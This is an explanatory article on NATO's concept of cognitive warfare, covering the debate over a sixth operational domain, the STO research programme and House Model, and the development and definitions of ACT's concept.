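# NATO's cognitive warfare concept and the debate over a sixth operational domain

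## What NATO means by an operational domain

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage over an opponent by influencing how soldiers, political leaders or ordinary citizens perceive, judge and decide. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the defence alliance of European and North American states, sorts military activity into five operational domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Since 2020 some officers and scholars have proposed the human mind as a sixth, while others reply that thinking is part of everything armed forces do and cannot form a separate domain. To follow the debate, readers need to know what NATO's members have agreed "domain" means and which parts of NATO have the authority to agree on that meaning.

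### Bodies that decide and bodies that advise

The North Atlantic Council, in which every member state has a seat, takes NATO's main political decisions. NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* describes it as the "ultimate authority" at the head of a network of committees. The Military Committee, where senior officers represent the member states, brings forward the key proposals for military decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2003). The nations on the Military Committee also approve joint doctrine, the published guidance for commanders and their staffs, so a definition marked "NATO Agreed" there has the consent of the member governments.

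Two strategic commands work below these bodies. Allied Command Operations, under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, runs NATO's operations from Mons, Belgium. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares the Alliance's future capabilities and drafts new concepts. General André Lanata, who led ACT until 2021, described that role in his preface to *Cognitive Warfare*, a volume of symposium papers edited by Claverie, Prébot and colleagues (2022). The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is NATO's body for shared defence research, a network of about 6,000 scientists from member and partner nations.

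Neither ACT nor the STO can commit the Alliance to a policy. *Cognitive Warfare*, a separate research report from NATO's Chief Scientist, includes an STO disclaimer that its conclusions are not the official position of NATO or of any government. Readers can easily mistake such work for NATO policy, because much of the writing on cognitive warfare carries NATO's name and comes from one of these two bodies or from an individual they invited to contribute.

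### How cyberspace and space joined the list

The older domains of land, sea and air match the division of militaries into armies, navies and air forces. Allied Command Transformation notes that many members' militaries still run operations in each domain largely independently.

NATO agreed to add cyberspace to its operational domains on 14 June 2016, as Baldor (2016) reported in *Air, land, sea, cyber*. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that the Allies had no particular country in mind. Heads of state and government formally recognized the new domain at their Warsaw summit in July, declaring in a communiqué quoted by Security Affairs that NATO must defend itself in cyberspace "as effectively as it does in the air, on land, and at sea". In a fact sheet that December, NATO (2016) listed expected gains that were partly administrative, including more attention to training and military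 planning and a better framework for managing resources and skills.

Early outside assessments found little change. Piret Pernik, an Estonian security analyst, wrote in Eesti.ca in the month of the summit that NATO seemed to be continuing cyber defence mostly as before, though she could judge only intentions. The following year, HCSS (2017), a think tank in The Hague, found that NATO's requirements for cyber capabilities still did not cover the full scope of cyberspace as a domain. It also called for a clearer division of roles between the strategic commands and the member states.

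Recognition as a domain can change NATO's command structure without creating a command equal in standing to those of the older domains. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe's advisers for air, land and sea each head a full command. For cyberspace, NATO set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre inside the existing headquarters at Mons, where it can draw on the staff already there, according to War on the Rocks' *What Is NATO Really Doing in Cyberspace?*.

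Space followed in 2019, according to Finabel (2024), a cooperation body of European armies. *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), the publication from which all other NATO doctrine derives, describes a space domain that begins where the atmosphere no longer has a noticeable effect on flying objects. It also attributes a wider change in how NATO operates to the recognition of cyberspace and space, and compares that change to the arrival of air power, which pushed separate services to plan jointly.

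### The definition of 2022

NATO took both decisions without a definition of "domain" that a reader could find. Hervé Le Guyader, a French engineer and an early advocate of a sixth domain, looked for one while preparing his paper for the June 2021 symposium. In his chapter of the volume by Claverie and colleagues, he reports finding none in some fifty doctrine documents. NATO's planning directive used the word, but for six categories for analysing a situation: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information. Le Guyader turned to outside authors, including Peter Garretson, who defines a domain as "a space in which forces can maneuver to create effects". *Defining the 'Domain' in Multi-Domain*, published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military think tank, argues that this definition also misses some important points. People who argued in 2020 and 2021 over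 whether cognition was a domain therefore had no agreed standard for deciding.

In July 2022, NATO's members defined an operational domain as a "specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply within an "engagement space", the part of their surroundings where they plan and carry out actions. A note to the definition names five domains: maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. Two Swiss officers, Patrick Hofstetter and Flurin Jossen, give the date in *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*. The same definition appears as an agreed term in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025).

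Garretson thought of a domain as a space, but NATO's members chose to define it in terms of capabilities and activities. An aircraft carrier is a maritime capability that serves as a base for air capabilities, and neither classification depends on which service owns the ship. The word "operational" does not refer here to the operational level of command, which lies between strategy and tactics. NATO uses domains to analyse which capabilities it needs and to organise forces, both when members build them and when commanders employ them.

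The definition is broad. NATO concedes that the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries radio and radar signals, and the acoustic spectrum could each be viewed as a distinctive sphere of capabilities and activities, so on the wording alone both would seem to qualify. NATO excludes them because they are strongly interconnected with all five domains, but this is a weak test, since cyberspace also runs through ships, aircraft and satellites. In its 2022 doctrine, NATO also excludes information because, it says, information activities use the capabilities of the existing domains to affect what people think. The number of domains is set by the note's list, not by the definition.

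Members use the list of domains mainly in multi-domain operations (MDO), NATO's approach to coordinating activity across all of them. NATO's January 2023 definition describes MDO as the "orchestration of military activities across all operational domains and environments". Commanders are to synchronise these with non-military activities so that the Alliance can "create converging effects at the speed of relevance", which means acting from several directions in time to matter.

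That definition became NATO policy in stages. In 2021 the Military Committee tasked the two strategic commands with developing an initial concept (Reynolds 2022, *Multi-Domain Operations*). ACT wrote a working definition at the Committee's request (Scherrenburg 2022, *How C2 Will Be Affected by or Will Affect MDO*). All the member nations approved the full concept on 19 May 2023 (JAPCC).

### Domains, environments, dimensions and instruments of power

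NATO has three other terms that readers easily confuse with "domain". One is "environment", which means the surroundings in which an activity takes place. NATO recognises four natural environments (maritime, land, air and space) and two that permeate them, the electromagnetic environment and the information environment. The information environment includes information itself; the people, organisations and systems that handle it; and the cognitive, virtual and physical space in which they do so.

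A dimension, or "effect dimension" in full, describes the kind of consequence an action has. The physical dimension covers people, places and objects. The virtual dimension covers data and the systems that store and transmit it. The cognitive dimension covers what audiences perceive, believe and want, and how they decide and behave.

An instrument of power is a means by which a state pursues its aims. NATO counts four: diplomatic, information, military and economic. The operational domains structure the military instrument.

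Suppose a NATO warship shells a radar station on a hostile coast. The ship and its guns are capabilities of the maritime domain. The shells cross from the maritime environment into the land environment, and when a resident posts a video of the explosion, the event also enters the information environment. In the physical dimension, the shelling wrecks a building and an antenna. In the virtual dimension, the enemy's air-defence network loses the radar's data. In the cognitive dimension, the local commander is frightened and orders the remaining radars switched off, while people who watch the video change their minds about who is winning. The state that ordered the strike has used its military instrument of power. If its foreign ministry then defends the strike to neutral governments, the state is also using its diplomatic instrument.

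NATO already treats cognition as a dimension that actions in any domain can affect, and holds that physical and virtual effects lead to some form of cognitive effect. According to the Chief Scientist's report, NATO does not recognise cognition as a separate domain, and cognitive warfare cuts across the existing ones.

The word "information" is more confusing because NATO uses it for an environment, an instrument of power and one of the six categories in the planning directive. Some countries also use it for a domain.

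### National lists and the rule of consensus

Several NATO members have national lists of operational domains that differ from the one they agreed in NATO. The comparison below draws on Hofstetter and Jossen, except for the British entry, which comes from the United Kingdom's own additions to the 2022 doctrine.

| Country | Difference from NATO's five domains |
|---|---|
| Spain | Reportedly adds a cognitive domain, for six in all |
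| Poland | Reportedly recognises a cognitive domain |
| United Kingdom | Keeps five, but widens cyberspace to "cyber and electromagnetic" |
| France | Keeps five *milieux* (domains) and adds two *champs* (fields), information and electromagnetic |
| Italy | Adds physical, virtual and cognitive dimensions, and information and electromagnetic environments |
| United States (Army) | Adds physical, information and human dimensions that cut across the five |
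| Switzerland (not a NATO member) | Counts seven, with separate electromagnetic and information domains |

The Spanish and Polish entries matter most for cognition but have the weakest support. For Spain, Hofstetter and Jossen cite the defence ministry's 2020 strategy for technology and innovation and a think-tank report. For Poland, they cite a 2018 journal article by Zbigniew Modrzejewski on information operations. None of these is military doctrine. The Spanish claim is firmer than the Polish one because the ministry's strategy has official standing, but the strategy is better evidence of what the ministry wants to research than of how Spanish commanders organise their forces.

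France treats an area of confrontation as a domain (*milieu*) only if it has its own command structure, which its two "fields" lack. By that standard, NATO's cyberspace domain would be a marginal case because its centre sits inside another headquarters. A cognitive domain would need its own command structure as well as a definition.

NATO's list of operational domains is an agreement among its member governments. NATO decides by consensus, which means that members do not vote but consult until they reach a decision all can accept. The rule applies at every level of the committee structure, including working groups, although a NATO Defense College report points out that the 1949 treaty does not directly mention it. According to the Congressional Research Service, consensus is less demanding than unanimity because governments do not have to state a vote in favour, so a government with doubts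 can simply refrain from objecting.

Hofstetter and Jossen conclude that NATO's list of domains represents the members' "lowest common denominator" and that its theoretical basis is too thin to settle what counts as a domain. The treatment of the electromagnetic spectrum supports their conclusion. Advocates of a cognitive domain would therefore need to do more than show that cognition fits the 2022 wording. Every member government would have to accept a change to the note, so one firm objection could stop it. The question of adding cyberspace went up to heads of state and government.

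## How NATO's work on cognitive warfare proceeded from 2021

NATO has kept its list of domains at five since 2019, but several NATO bodies have taken up cognitive warfare as a separate subject. According to the Chief Scientist's report, ACT's Innovation Hub began exploring it in 2020 as a new form of warfare and suggested that NATO consider a sixth domain, the "Human Domain". From 2021, STO scientists studied how cognitive attacks work and what research NATO lacked, while ACT's staff wrote a military concept, a document that describes a problem and how forces should deal with it.

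### A scientific meeting and a competition

France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare in Bordeaux on 21 June 2021. The meeting produced the volume of papers edited by Claverie and colleagues, in which Le Guyader argued for a sixth domain. François du Cluzel, who wrote the Innovation Hub's study of cognitive warfare, was one of the editors. The papers express their authors' own views.

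That autumn NATO ran an Innovation Challenge on countering cognitive warfare. Entrants had to propose ways to detect and counter threats to what the organisers called "the cognitive domain" of NATO and Allied forces. The organisers used "domain" loosely, a year before NATO defined the term. The Chief Scientist's report mentions the challenge among several initiatives that led NATO to want a sounder scientific base, but does not link it to any tool that NATO later adopted.

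### The specialist team and its House Model

The STO already had two related projects under other names. One ran from 2019 to 2023 and dealt with the military use of social media. The other ran from 2020 to 2023 and collected lessons from countering hybrid warfare, which combines military and non-military means, often below the threshold of armed conflict.

The first STO group devoted entirely to cognitive warfare was HFM-ST-356, a specialist team named after the STO's Human Factors and Medicine committee. ACT and seven Allied nations took part. The team assessed what science and technology NATO would need to defend itself, and its 2023 report, *Mitigating and Responding to Cognitive Warfare*, proposed a roadmap for research and investment.

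The team summarized its findings in a diagram called the House Model. The roof is the attacker's goal, to "disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making". The foundation is NATO's security and defence, together with its legal and ethical frameworks. Seven areas of knowledge stand between them. Three are pillars, each a science of how people think or behave, and four are bars that run across all the pillars.

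| Part of the house | Knowledge area | What researchers need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Top bar | Situational awareness and sense-making | What helps or stops people making sense of ambiguous events |
| Second bar | Cognitive effects | How an actor tries to affect an audience, for example by distorting or distracting |
| Third bar | Modus operandi | How adversaries combine and time their methods, and where a defender could intervene |
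| Bottom bar | Technology enablers and force multipliers | What artificial intelligence, big data, communications technology and biotechnology add |
| Pillar | Cognitive neuroscience | The bodily and neurological mechanisms of reasoning and deciding |
| Pillar | Cognitive and behavioural science | The psychology of decisions, emotion, communication and trust |
| Pillar | Social and cultural science | The social, economic and political conditions that shape behaviour |

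A red team, which plays the adversary, starts at the roof of the house with a goal and works down to the means of reaching it. A blue team, which plays the defender, starts from what law and ethics allow and works up through the sciences to possible countermeasures.

The team also linked the house to a decision cycle that the American military theorist John Boyd described in the 1970s. In this cycle, a commander observes (gathers information), orients (filters and interprets it), decides, acts, and then starts again by observing the results. An adversary can interfere at any of these stages.

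Suppose an adversary wants to delay a NATO convoy that has to pass through an allied town by morning. During the night it posts a fabricated video of soldiers running over a child. When the convoy's staff observe, they see hundreds of posts, most of them from automated accounts, and take a few calls from a frightened town hall. When they orient, they remember that an army truck injured someone there the year before, so the video seems plausible. The commander decides to avoid the town and take a mountain road. The convoy acts on the order and arrives five hours late. The adversary then films the empty main street and presents the footage as proof that the soldiers have something to hide, and the staff see that footage first when they next observe.

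Each part of the house explains some of this. Technology supplied the video and the accounts, and the adversary's modus operandi was to strike at night and exploit an old grievance. The cognitive effect was distortion, and the staff's sense-making failed. Neuroscience might explain how lack of sleep weakened their judgement, psychology why a vivid report outweighed a dull one, and social science why the townspeople were ready to believe the worst of soldiers. A defender working upwards would first ask whether the law allows the army to monitor posts by an ally's citizens. The defender could then turn to practical measures, such as training the staff to trace a video's origin or posting a liaison officer whom the mayor trusts.

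The House Model is useful for sorting research and finding where a countermeasure might act, but it does not estimate how much any countermeasure would help. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a liaison officer would save the convoy one hour or all five.

### The STO's research programme

In 2022 the Science and Technology Board, which governs the STO, named cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge, with Norway in the lead. The Board uses such challenges, which typically last a year, to mark a subject as important and to get experts to turn a broad problem into specific projects. For this one, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment hosted a workshop in November 2022 with over 75 participants from 16 nations. They divided the problem into four parts:

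- the technology-enabled methods that adversaries use to influence decisions;
- the changes in behaviour that adversaries want;
- the training, technology and policy that could protect people;
- the resilience of society as a whole.

The Board approved six new activities the following spring. In April 2023 the STO and NATO's Public Diplomacy Division brought together officials, companies and academics at NATO headquarters to discuss disinformation. Later that year the STO held a research symposium in Madrid with the same title as the specialist team's report and has published the proceedings.

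By 20 April 2025 the STO counted 20 activities on cognitive warfare. They involved more than 200 experts from 26 Allied and partner nations, as well as ACT and four other NATO organisations. Going by the chart in the Chief Scientist's report, eleven activities were complete, four were active, three were planned and two awaited the Board's approval. (The text of the report gives five as active, which would make 21.)

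The project codes on that chart show that three of the eleven completed activities were symposia, four were exploratory teams, which scope a subject before anyone commits to a full study, and one was the specialist team. Only three were research task groups, the STO's usual form for longer joint research, and two of those were the social media and hybrid warfare projects that started before 2021. By April 2025, the STO had done a good deal of exploratory work but had finished little long-running research begun under the heading of cognitive warfare. The active projects may change that. One deals with cognitive training and teamwork among army personnel, another with warning signs of cognitive warfare in cyberspace, and a third with technology ranging from monitoring tools to assistance by artificial intelligence.

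Fourteen of the 20 activities are closed to the public. The report's text calls them classified, but its chart describes them as "NATO UNCLASSIFIED or above". NATO UNCLASSIFIED marks official material that is not secret but that NATO has not released to the public, so the 14 may include activities that are not secret. Four of the six activities that NATO can release have reports on the STO's website.

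Most public information about the programme comes from the programme itself. Janet Blatny, the only contributor listed in the Chief Scientist's report, also co-edited the specialist team's report. The statement in the Chief Scientist's report that STO research has improved NATO's understanding and response is therefore a self-assessment. The same report describes the STO's studies as purely defensive, but in its foreword the Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, calls for investment in NATO's ability both to defend against cognitive warfare and to conduct it.

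### ACT's concept: from commission to approval

ACT's work on cognitive warfare grew out of the 2021 NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-term guide to how the Alliance's forces should develop. One of the guide's five aims is cognitive superiority, which means understanding, deciding and acting better than an adversary. The Military Committee, made up of the member states' military representatives, commissioned a cognitive warfare concept as part of the agenda for carrying out the guide, but this did not mean it had accepted the result.

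ACT held three workshops in 2022, the first to define the problem and the other two to generate and develop solutions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Workshop* (2022), 167 people took part in total. They came from 20 NATO nations, ten NATO centres of excellence (specialised institutes), the STO, industry and NATO's own commands. Spain's joint headquarters hosted the last workshop in Madrid that September.

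One conclusion was that NATO needs "distributed sensing" combined with central sense-making. People with local cultural and social knowledge would report what they notice, and a central staff would look for patterns. Another conclusion was that the cognitive dimension poses many of the same challenges as cyberspace. That comparison could encourage advocates of a sixth domain, since NATO had made cyberspace a domain six years earlier, but ACT's summary calls cognition a dimension throughout.

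NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) planned to write an exploratory concept in early 2023, test and refine it, and deliver the final version by summer 2024. According to a fact sheet (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023), ACT's experimentation and wargaming branch would assess the first version to inform the final one. ACT published a working definition of cognitive warfare in April 2023.

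One result from the testing year is public. It appears in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025), an article written in her own name by Tanna Krewson, ACT's subject-matter expert and the concept's self-described architect. She recalls a simulation event at which most national representatives agreed that their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. Krewson takes this as evidence of a blind spot. She gives no numbers, and the representatives were asked only for their opinions, so their answers cannot show whether they were easy to manipulate or whether anything in the concept would have protected them.

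NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) missed its target and was still developing the concept on 3 July 2024, with direct contributions from over 20 member nations, according to its announcement, *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). ACT planned to follow the concept with an immersive demonstration for senior decision-makers, further war games and advice on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. It also wanted to include cognitive warfare in NATO's defence planning, which sets out the forces and equipment members should provide.

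The approved concept is dated 2025. Krewson labels it "Bi-SC", NATO's abbreviation for a joint product of its two strategic commands. In December 2025, ACT's commander was already writing about how to put it into operation (Vandier, 2025, *The Battle for Minds*).

It is less clear who approved the concept and on what day. The Defence Academy of the UK's *Defence Academy strengthens NATO cognitive resilience* (2026) calls it "recently endorsed" in June 2026. Krewson and Peter Clarke, a principal author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, call it "recently approved" that September in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). Neither piece names the approving body or gives a date. The Chief Scientist's report, with figures up to April 2025, still cites the concept as exploratory work from 2023, so approval probably came after April 2025. A document dated 2025 could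 also have received its final endorsement in early 2026, which would fit "recently" better. The wording seems to have been settled earlier, because an undated ACT page uses the approved concept's definition while still describing the concept as exploratory.

The concept's weight depends on who approved it. If all the member nations did, as they did for the multi-domain operations concept, it has their governments' backing. If the two commanders approved it on their own authority, it guides their headquarters but commits no government.

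### Teaching and doctrine in 2026

ACT published the first issue of a monthly newsletter, *Perception*, in September 2025 to build a network of people interested in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *NATO COGWAR Newsletter* (2025) reproduces the introduction to that issue. ComplexDiscovery reports that the fifth issue followed in January 2026, and that the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, published a paper in 2026 on what cognitive warfare targets.

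In June the NATO Defense College devoted its annual Conference of Commandants in Rome to teaching cognitive resilience. The 108 participants came from 67 colleges and institutions in 25 Allied and 20 partner countries (NATO Defense College, *The Human Mind as a Battlespace*, 2026). In mixed groups, they discussed how to change curricula so that officers learn to recognise manipulation. The most concrete outcome the Defence Academy of the UK lists is a plan to develop learning materials with the NATO Defense College.

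A change in doctrine may prove more important. NATO has moved its doctrine on psychological operations, the delivery of messages to chosen audiences, into the group of publications on strategic communications. According to Krewson and Clarke, the move met resistance, and the doctrine is the first publication in that group to cite the cognitive warfare concept by name. Governments have therefore accepted a text that cites the concept, though this does not mean that they have accepted everything in the concept.

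Members have been slower to provide the means. Krewson and Clarke write that members have not met most of the requirements for strategic communications agreed in NATO's defence planning. Strategic communications is among the best established of the tools that the concept draws on, so the shortfall suggests that members may also be slow to provide newer ones.

On 4 November 2026 the Italian news site Formiche.net published *Guerra cognitiva, il nuovo rapporto Nato sulle minacce alla capacità decisionale* (Bentivoglio, 2026), an article about a "new" NATO report on threats to decision-making. The title and contents it describes are those of the Chief Scientist's report, which the STO had already put online on 19 December 2025, according to its catalogue entry. The report's figures go no further than April 2025.

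### Evidence that countermeasures work

The numbers of workshops, experts and projects measure how much attention NATO has given to cognitive warfare, but not whether its soldiers and citizens have become harder to manipulate. To test that, researchers could train one group of staff officers to recognise fabricated reports, leave a similar group untrained, and compare the decisions of both in the same exercise. The Chief Scientist's report sets out what science NATO needs but describes no such trial. If the restricted projects have produced results, outsiders cannot assess them.

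Two commentaries from January 2026 suggest that the programme still had this work to do. *War is a mind game* (Havlik and Horáček, 2026), a paper for the NATO Defense College, discusses NATO's current countermeasures, which include strategic communications, efforts to build trust, and "pre-bunking", or warning people about a manipulation before they meet it. It argues that these do not fully address the deeper psychological vulnerabilities that adversaries exploit. This is a judgement about what the measures cover and does not show that they fail.

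James Giordano of the US National Defense University, who worked on NATO's early studies from 2018, wants the Chief Scientist's agenda to lead to trained forces and measurable indicators. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (2026), he argues that the measure of success is shifting from how far a message spreads to lasting changes in attitudes and behaviour, such as people's willingness to support military action. This standard is sensible but demanding, because public support for a war also depends on casualties, prices and elections.

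Krewson and Clarke, who want NATO to do more, concede that the evidence for influence operations of every kind is "thin". Their strongest example is the British response to the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. The government quickly released intelligence that identified Russia's military intelligence service as responsible, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, Britain took nearly a decade to release the intelligence, and no coalition formed.

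The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in more than the speed of disclosure. By 2018 Russia had annexed Crimea and its relations with the West were far worse, which could explain much of the stronger response. Krewson and Clarke also acknowledge that releasing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not prevent it. They therefore propose that disclosure should aim to make the adversary's operations harder and more expensive, a lower bar than changing minds at scale. The claim that it does so also needs evidence, and apart from the expulsions they offer no measure of the harm to Russia.

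## What NATO's concept says cognitive warfare is

NATO's definition of cognitive warfare changed between 2023 and 2025, from a set of activities in ACT's exploratory concept to a contest in the approved concept. The comparison below uses the 2023 wording as quoted by van der Klaauw (2024), a Dutch naval officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, and the 2025 wording from Krewson and Clarke.

| | Exploratory concept (2023) | Approved concept (2025) |
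|---|---|---|
| What cognitive warfare is | "Activities" coordinated with the other instruments of power | "The fight for cognitive superiority" |
| What the participants do | Influence, protect or disrupt the cognition of individuals and groups | Contest, through deliberate and coordinated military and non-military activities |
| Purpose | To affect attitudes and behaviour, and so gain an advantage over an adversary | To gain, maintain and protect a cognitive advantage |
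| When it happens | Not stated | Throughout the "continuum of competition", from peace to war |

The newer definition depends on cognitive superiority. *A Primer On The Functional Trinity Of The Information Environment* quotes NATO's working definition of that term, which requires "faster, deeper, and broader understanding" than an adversary's. This standard suits a military headquarters, whose staff may understand a situation sooner or later than the enemy's. It is harder to apply to a population, since nobody can say which of two electorates has the deeper understanding. Yet Krewson argues that adversaries mostly attack through civil society, because armed forces are better protected.

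### From an activity to a contest

The 2023 definition treated cognitive warfare as an activity, so a government that neither ran cognitive operations nor defended against them was not conducting it. The 2025 definition treats it as a contest, which means the same government is already involved and may be losing. The change helps those who want NATO to act continuously instead of waiting for an attack.

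The concept also affects how NATO thinks about its existing tools. Krewson and Clarke compare cognitive warfare to submarine warfare, in which a torpedo is a tool rather than the warfare itself. They argue that propaganda, bombardment and psychological operations are likewise tools that forces use in cognitive warfare. They also call cognitive warfare "the battlespace", which confuses a fight with the place where it happens and makes cognition sound like a domain.

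In the newsletter article *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, 360isr argues that cognitive warfare is an activity and always has been. The article responds to a LinkedIn post by Clarke, who wrote that a radar jammer is only a capability used in electronic warfare, not electronic warfare itself. 360isr replies that American doctrine defines electronic warfare as "any action" that uses electromagnetic energy to control the spectrum or attack an enemy, so jamming is electronic warfare. It adds that commanders have always fought to change the enemy's will, and that China and Russia treat cognitive warfare as operations to plan and carry out. It also objects on practical grounds to treating cognitive warfare as a contest, because nobody can assign a contest to a unit, budget for it or assess its results.

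Clarke replied in a comment that 360isr had relied on an early version, which the drafters had since rewritten extensively. He added that the Military Committee has endorsed the final version. If so, the 2025 definition has the committee's authority as well as that of the two strategic commanders.

Clarke is right about the jammer, which is a device, and 360isr is right about jamming, which is an action. The approved concept keeps the word "activities" for what people do in the contest, and commanders can assign, fund and assess those activities. Krewson and Clarke themselves want information operations staff to have clear authority over any activity whose main purpose is cognitive. The dispute is largely about whether the name should refer to the contest or to the activities within it.

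NATO's publications have not settled on one meaning of "cognitive warfare". In January 2026, Havlik and Horáček still defined it as an activity, "the weaponisation of information". In June 2026, Krewson called in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter* for a formal taxonomy to separate cognitive warfare itself from adversaries' approaches, tactics, tools and effects. In her scheme, manipulating people through their identities is an approach, and disinformation is one tactic used in it.

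### How the exploratory concept describes an attack

The 2023 text sorts the means of cognitive warfare by how new they are. Traditional means include physical force, newspapers, broadcasting and personal contact. Existing technology includes social media, big data, games and wearable devices. Emerging technology includes deepfakes, other uses of artificial intelligence and "neuroweapons", which would act on the nervous system.

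They also listed what makes people vulnerable. Individuals are at greater risk if they lack knowledge or have rigid worldviews, and manipulators can exploit strong emotions and the need to belong. Groups are at risk when they are polarised or when an outsider can undermine their trust in institutions. For nations, the risks include poor media literacy. Liberal democracy is also listed as a risk because democratic governments reject authoritarian methods of control.

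The drafters expected an attacker to seek five effects:

- to obstruct decisions by disrupting Boyd's decision cycle;
- to divide and polarise society;
- to exploit people's identities;
- to exploit the stories that groups and nations tell about themselves;
- to weaken the will to fight.

The drafters also suggested that growing support for anti-establishment populism may sometimes be a sign that adversaries' attacks have worked. This is a risky inference for a military staff to make, since voters also turn to populist parties over wages, housing or immigration. The drafters acknowledged that genuine debate can be hard to tell apart from hostile exploitation of it.

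### Differences from older military functions

Krewson and Clarke illustrate the older functions with a campaign to break an enemy's will. The attacker shells the enemy's soldiers while using leaflets, broadcasts and online posts to tell them that their commanders have abandoned them. The shelling is meant to make this claim feel true.

The messages are propaganda, and psychological operations is the capability used to write and deliver them. Information operations is the function responsible for deciding that the effect is worth pursuing and for coordinating everything that supports it, including the guns. Strategic communications is responsible for deciding whether the force should do any of this and for making sure it does so properly. Cognitive warfare is the whole struggle over whether the targeted soldiers keep fighting, so it also includes what their own commanders do to keep them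 loyal.

The term "hybrid warfare" describes how an attacker combines means, while "cognitive warfare" describes what the attacker is aiming at. Suppose a state uses hackers, proxies and economic pressure to shut down a power network. This is hybrid warfare whatever the reason for it. It is also part of cognitive warfare if the state mainly wanted people to lose confidence in a government that could not keep the power on.

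The Chief Scientist's report distinguishes cognitive warfare from psychological operations differently. Psychological operations have approved audiences and specific objectives, whereas cognitive warfare may have neither. Those who wage it may not know what change in behaviour will result, and often they want to create chaos. This fairly describes a hostile state that spreads confusion, but it is hard to reconcile with the approved concept, in which the activities are deliberate and coordinated. Giordano recalls that NATO's early studies stressed that cognitive warfare was not merely "PSYOPS with better tools".

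### The bridge example

Krewson and Clarke use an action's primary purpose to decide whether it belongs to cognitive warfare, because almost any military action affects what somebody thinks. In their example, a commander destroys a bridge to cut a supply route, and local people conclude that their government cannot protect them. The strike is not cognitive warfare, because that conclusion is a by-product. It would be if the commander chose the bridge because of what its loss would mean to those people.

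The example does not quite fit their requirement that the primary objective include "not just what people think, but how they think". Losing faith in their government changes what people think, but not how they think. Applied strictly, the requirement would exclude the second strike as well.

The commander's side can apply the test because it has the orders and knows why planners chose the target. An outside observer has only the broken bridge and the circumstances of the strike. Suppose trucks carried ammunition across the bridge every night, the strike came two days before an election, and the attacker's television channels showed the wreckage for a week. The trucks suggest that the strike was aimed at the supplies, while the date and the broadcasts suggest that it was aimed at the population.

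The attacker probably wanted both effects. To find the primary one, the observer would have to ask whether the attacker would still have struck the bridge if no supplies had crossed it, or if nobody had been watching. A single strike is rarely enough to answer this, but captured orders might, and repeated strikes on bridges without military traffic would be good evidence.

Attackers also have a legal reason to hide a cognitive purpose. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on military objectives and bans violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A bridge that carries ammunition can be a lawful target, but it is unlawful to destroy a bridge with no military value just for the impression its loss makes on civilians.

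*Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a review of the academic literature, cites Claverie and du Cluzel's view that an action counts as cognitive warfare only if the cognitive effect is its objective. The review itself treats intent as secondary, because cognitive effects often do harm whatever the action's purpose. Counting every action with such effects would spare observers from having to judge intent, but it would make nearly every act of war part of cognitive warfare. A definition based on purpose therefore works better for organising NATO's own operations than for classifying an adversary's.

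Influence campaigns are even harder to classify. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by design*, the CCDCOE's 2026 paper argues that victims experience the induced change as their own thinking. If so, an observer would have to establish that an attack had taken place before asking about its purpose. The argument is also dangerous, because anyone who accepts it can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of a successful attack.

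### Machines as targets

Krewson describes the target of cognitive warfare as "both human and machine cognition", although neither definition mentions machines. An illustration in the Chief Scientist's report also shows attacks on both human and artificial cognition. Machines are included because people now leave some observing and interpreting to software. If an adversary corrupts the program that sorts incoming reports for a headquarters, the staff can reason well and still reach the wrong decision.

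A study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, summarised in the June newsletter, shows how such software can mislead people even without an attack. Researchers gave language models about 1,000 texts in each of three languages: English, Lithuanian and Russian. The models classified each text as positive or negative, and as supporting or opposing Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States or China. They did best in English and worst in Russian, where about one classification in three may be wrong.

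Officers who used these models to follow Russian opinion would start with a distorted picture, and an adversary who knew the models' weaknesses could try to distort it further. Further training on the task improved results more than better instructions or examples did. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model from 2024, performed best overall, so the error rate may not apply to the stronger models of late 2026.

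Counting machines as targets complicates the division of work that Krewson and Clarke propose. They would have cyber staff handle operations on machines, and information operations staff handle operations that use the same networks to reach people. But an operation might corrupt a headquarters' software to mislead the officers who rely on it. Under Krewson and Clarke's rule about machines, this operation would go to cyber staff, but under their rule about primary purpose, it would go to information operations staff.

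### Deppe and Schaal's assessment

In 2024 Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, assessed the exploratory concept as a tool for political science. They used eight criteria for judging concepts that the political scientist John Gerring proposed in 2001.

| Criterion | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together, and does the concept differ from its neighbours? | Sufficient, but many features also fit hybrid warfare |
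| Operationalisation | Can researchers identify and measure cases? | Difficult, because much of the activity is covert and some of the technology is still to come |
| Validity | Does the concept capture what it names? | Hard to establish without clear cases |
| Field utility | Is it more useful than rival concepts? | Not yet, though it may become so |
| Resonance | Does the term mean something to its audience? | Yes in military circles, but "warfare" can put others off |
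| Contextual range | Does it work in other languages and cultures? | It translates well but overlaps with Russian and Chinese concepts |
| Parsimony | Is it concise? | The name is, but the list of features is too long |
| Analytical utility | Does it help research? | Useful for thinking about future threats, impractical for studying present ones |

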